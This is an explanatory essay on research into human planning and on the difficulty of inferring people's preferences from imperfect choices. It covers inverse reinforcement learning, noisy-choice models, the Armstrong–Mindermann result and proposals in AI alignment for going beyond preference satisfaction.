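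People were less flexible about direction. In a third experiment, 291 people could click on the circles in any order, and those who knew that the largest rewards were at the far end usually looked there first. But when the large rewards could be anywhere, people worked forwards from the start more often than they needed to, which did little harm.

Callaway's participants seem more sensible than those who stopped at every large loss, but they had practised, knew where large rewards could be, and didn't have to remember what they uncovered because it stayed on the screen. As Callaway and colleagues acknowledge, clicking may itself change how people plan. Their results show that people can direct their attention well when somebody has laid out the problem for them, but not that people plan well in general.

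In most real problems, people first have to decide what to include. In 2022 Mark Ho and colleagues proposed that people plan with a simplified map, chosen so that

value of a map = value of the plan it leads to − cost of keeping its details in mind.

A maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 possible maps, because each obstacle can be on the map or off it. If only two obstacles affect the best route, a map of those two leads to the same plan as the full map and is easier to remember. Ho and colleagues had people find their way through mazes and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, belonged on the best map. They can't have found that map by comparing all 128, since that would have taken more work than planning with the full one. The theory doesn't explain how they selected the obstacles.

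Subgoals save work in a similar way. In 2023 Carlos Correa and colleagues asked 806 people about their subgoals when travelling through 30 small networks. The answers fitted the idea that people choose subgoals that reduce the effort of planning without making the result much worse. They fitted a simpler rule even better, that people choose places on many of the shortest routes between other places, such as a central station. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* cites further evidence, including an experiment in which people choosing between two equally long paths preferred the one that crossed fewer boundaries between clusters of places.

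### How far ahead people look

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a harder problem, a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The game has about 1.2×10¹⁶ positions in which nobody has won yet. They built a model that scores positions by simple patterns, searches the most promising continuations and sometimes overlooks a pattern. They fitted it to each player's moves and used the length of its main line of play to estimate how far ahead the player looked.

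Thirty people played the game over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose from roughly five moves to six, and their ratings rose by about 90 points, enough for a player to score about 63 percent against her earlier self. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. They also found deeper planning and fewer oversights among 1,000 people who played the game on their phones.

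These depths are probably too high. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that players report looking less far ahead, and that the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. The model also plans later moves only loosely. The evidence that depth increases with practice is stronger than the evidence for any particular depth. Looking further ahead doesn't guarantee better play. Another 30 people were given 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time, they planned further ahead but didn't play better, possibly because they overlooked more.

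How far ahead people plan also depends on the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compares people with planners that look between one and eight steps ahead. For most problems, people's first attempts best matched the planner that looked just far enough to find a solution. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes a model of people who are new to a game and compares it with an expert model that searches deeper, about five moves ahead. An observer who measures how far a person looks ahead in one activity therefore can't assume that she looks equally far ahead in another.

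### From minutes to lifetimes

Wei Ji Ma, who worked on the four-in-a-row experiments, says in Medical Xpress' *Can we learn to think* (2023) that researchers still have to connect planning in the laboratory with planning in real life. Practice seems to be an especially important difference between the two. Callaway's participants completed 25 rounds in about twenty minutes and saw their score after each, but few people choose a career more than a handful of times, and the result may take decades to appear.

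Knapsack experiments also leave out part of the problem of planning a life, because the experimenter supplies the options and their values. A participant chooses among 12 items whose worth she knows, and filling the knapsack won't change what she wants from it. A person planning her life has to think of the options herself and may change her mind about their value along the way. Someone who comes within 3 percent of the best knapsack might still miss most of what her life could offer, and these experiments wouldn't detect it.

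### Losing a game one wants to win

The same experiments show why it is risky to infer preferences from choices. Russell's example is Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go champion who lost a match to the program AlphaGo by four games to one in 2016. Russell says Lee made at least one move that guaranteed he would lose, and that AlphaGo could detect this in some cases. A perfectly rational player who wants to win never makes such a move while he still has a winning one. An observer who assumed Lee was perfectly rational would therefore have to conclude that he didn't want to win, when in fact he did but couldn't work out how.

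Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer what an agent wants from what it does. It starts with the agent's behaviour and looks for rewards that would make that behaviour the best choice, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Russell suggested it in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published methods for it in 2000. They saw that too many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, if an agent values everything equally, anything it does is optimal.

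To allow for mistakes, researchers usually assume that people choose noisily:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)),

where Q(a) is the expected utility of action a and the sum covers every available action b. The number β works like the degree of rationality in Ortega and colleagues' model, so a person with a β of 0 chooses at random and one with a high β nearly always takes the best action.

Suppose a man wants to know whether a colleague prefers tea or coffee. He thinks the two equally likely, assumes that she values her favourite one unit more than the other, and sets β at 1. If she prefers tea, she will choose it with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, each day. Over four days she has tea three times and coffee once. These choices are e², or about 7.4, times as probable if she prefers tea as if she prefers coffee, so he should be about 88 percent confident that she prefers tea. If he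 had assumed that she was perfectly rational, neither preference could have explained why she chose both drinks.

This model works well for slips, which become rarer as their consequences get worse, but badly for Go. Suppose that in each of two positions one move wins and another loses. In the first position the losing move fails at once, and in the second it fails forty moves later. Both mistakes lose the game, so the model gives them the same probability. But a champion would almost never make the first and could easily make the second.

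In some positions the error is worse. Suppose an observer watches a player in ten positions that each contain a trap, where the losing move looks good and the winning move looks bad. The player falls into seven of them. If winning is worth one unit more than losing and β is 1, then under the noisy-choice model these moves are e⁴, or about 55, times as probable for someone who wants to lose as for someone who wants to win.

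### Several explanations for the same behaviour

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that we can't infer both a person's preferences and the flaws in their planning from behaviour alone. The smallest example has one position with two moves, one that wins and one that loses. The player wants either to win or to lose, and that preference might determine the move in four ways.

| How he chooses | His move if he wants to win | His move if he wants to lose |
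|---|---|---|
| He does what gets him what he wants | winning | losing |
| He does the opposite | losing | winning |
| He plays the winning move whatever he wants | winning | winning |
| He plays the losing move whatever he wants | losing | losing |

The player makes the losing move. Four of the eight combinations fit this move, and he wants to win in two of them and lose in the other two. If the observer considered all eight equally likely beforehand, the chance that he wants to win is still one half.

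Watching a player in more positions doesn't reveal what he wants. For any explanation of his behaviour, there is another in which he wants the opposite and does the opposite of what would achieve it. The two reversals cancel out, so both explanations predict the same move in every position he could face.

A natural objection is that a player who reliably does the opposite of what he should is far-fetched, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person would do is a million bits long. A full account of his preferences and planning also reproduces everything he would do, so it can't be much shorter.

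Several absurd accounts of the person's behaviour are hardly longer than the million-bit program, because each only adds a few lines to it. He might be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what he does. He might have no preferences at all and act on a fixed rule. He might also be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what he wants least, and want to avoid exactly what he does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true account is probably longer, because it also has to record which parts of the behaviour come from preferences and which from mistakes. They don't prove this, but the proof about the absurd accounts is enough to show that a preference for short explanations won't rule them out.

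If an observer asked Lee Sedol what he wanted, his answer would be one more piece of behaviour to interpret. It would be evidence of his preferences only if the observer assumed that people usually tell the truth about what they want.

Almost everyone who makes that assumption about Lee is right to make it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers only what can be inferred from behaviour and a preference for simpler explanations. People who watched the match also knew from experience what it is like to miss something while trying hard to win. As Russell points out, people can use their own minds to simulate other people's, which a machine can't do.

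Laboratory experiments suggest another way to infer preferences from flawed planning. If an experimenter pays participants for points, she can assume that they want to earn points and measure the flaws in their planning. An observer can then assume that people have the same flaws elsewhere and infer their preferences from their choices. The participants' behaviour can't prove that they want the money, but few would dispute it. It is much less certain that a person plans her career with the same flaws she shows in a laboratory task, such as moving a spider through a web.

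### Observers who allow for limited planning

Some researchers have built such assumptions into programs that infer preferences. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016) did this for people who hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. Suppose a woman values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 6, and divides the value of anything by one plus the number of minutes she has to wait for it. The café is eight minutes from her home. One doughnut shop is five minutes from her home in another direction, and a second is six minutes away on the road to the café.

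At home, the café is worth 10/9, or 1.11, to her and the nearer doughnut shop 6/6, or 1, so she sets off for the café. Six minutes later she reaches the second doughnut shop. The doughnut is now worth 6 and the café, two minutes further on, only 10/3, so she goes in for a doughnut. If she had wanted one all along, she would have gone to the nearer shop, but a simple observer would miss this and conclude that she prefers doughnuts. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote a program that takes such evidence into account, and its conclusions were broadly similar to those of people who saw the same kinds of route.

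That agreement is encouraging but limited. People who judge such routes may share the program's assumptions, and neither they nor the program could check the answer against what the walker wanted. The program also accounts only for flaws its designers thought of.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) modelled agents that plan a little, act, and then plan again. Someone who needs two keys to reach a gem might pick up the first, walk to the door and only then discover that she has to go back for the second. A perfect planner with the same goal would have collected both keys on the way, so an observer who expects perfect planning may conclude that she wants something else. Zhi-Xuan's program simulates many limited planners with different goals and keeps those whose actions match hers as she moves. In several simulated worlds, it identified goals more accurately than methods based on noisy choice,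 even when the agent backtracked or failed. The program needed a list of possible goals, an accurate model of the world and a suitable search method to attribute to the agent.

Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas (2023) let the amount of planning vary. Their method estimates both a person's goal and how many steps of computation she takes before acting. It did at least as well as noisy-choice models in tests on routes through mazes, what people meant by what they said, and moves in human chess games. In chess, it also attributed more computation to stronger players, although it was given no information about their strength, which is good evidence that the estimates measure something real.

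Models of this kind can reverse the conclusion about the player who fell into seven traps out of ten. Suppose he can't see far enough ahead to judge moves by anything but how they look. He will then tend to fall into the traps if he wants to win and avoid them if he wants to lose, because the losing moves look good and the winning moves look bad. The observer has changed only her assumption about how far he looks ahead, but with the same numbers as before, his moves are now 55 times as probable if he wants to win as if he wants to lose.

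Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2024 that even a slightly wrong model of how an agent chooses can lead to large errors about what it wants. An observer also cannot simply use a strong planning program as her model of a person. In a review of research on human planning, Kuperwajs (2026) notes that designers of artificial intelligence can build planners without regard to the limits of the human mind.

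Recent work tries to infer more of these limits from behaviour. In 2025 Sounak Banerjee, Mark Ho and colleagues combined inference with the idea that people plan using simplified maps. Their method uses a person's actions to estimate which objects she pays attention to. A driver who passes too close to a parked van, for example, may want to avoid hitting it but not have noticed it. The researchers tested the method on artificial drivers in traffic scenes recorded on real roads. These scenes are much closer to ordinary life than a grid with keys and gems, but the drivers weren't people, and the method estimates habits of attention, not what a driver wants from life.

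Over longer periods, the main difficulty may be knowing which options a person considered. Russell observes that somebody in the middle of typing a sentence doesn't wonder whether to abandon it and take an online course in rap. She is carrying out one small step of a larger plan and doesn't consider anything outside that step. An observer who treats every other possible action as one she rejected will infer thousands of preferences she doesn't have. To avoid this, he has to know which step she is on and how it serves her longer-term aims, and people's plans may differ.

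### Whether preferences are the right thing to infer

Even perfect planners can leave an observer unsure what they want in a sense that matters. Russell considers how a robot should treat a person who cares about her neighbour's well-being but also envies him. Suppose Alice's utility is

U = A + 0.6B − 0.4(B − A),

where A is her own well-being and B is Bob's. The second term represents her concern for Bob and the third her envy. The formula simplifies to 1.4A + 0.2B, so she makes exactly the same choices as someone who has no envy and cares about Bob only a seventh as much as about herself.

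A robot designed to satisfy every preference doesn't need to tell these two people apart. But Russell thinks designers could reasonably give no weight to a wish to see others suffer, and he considers doing the same for envy. A robot that ignored Alice's envy would give Bob's well-being 0.6 times the weight of hers, instead of one-seventh. To decide how to help her, it would need to know her reasons, which her choices between different values of A and B don't reveal.

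In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton criticise more broadly the idea of building machines to satisfy preferences. They argue that people often construct their preferences from values such as honesty or friendship, and that a ranking of outcomes leaves out most of what these values mean. Some values cannot be measured on a common scale, so a utility function that fits a person's choices may include trade-offs that she would reject. They also deny that rationality requires people to maximise expected utility. They propose that, instead of satisfying preferences, an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone it affects could agree on.

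The proposal doesn't require working out a person's ranking of all possible lives. Nobody knows how to do that, and the ranking may not exist. The proposal also gives an assistant a reason to refuse to help with something cruel, however much its user wants it. But a good assistant still has to understand what somebody is trying to do. A Go teacher can help her student without knowing how much he values winning compared with friendship or sleep, but she has to recognise that he made the losing move because he missed something. To do that, she needs some idea of how far ahead he can see.
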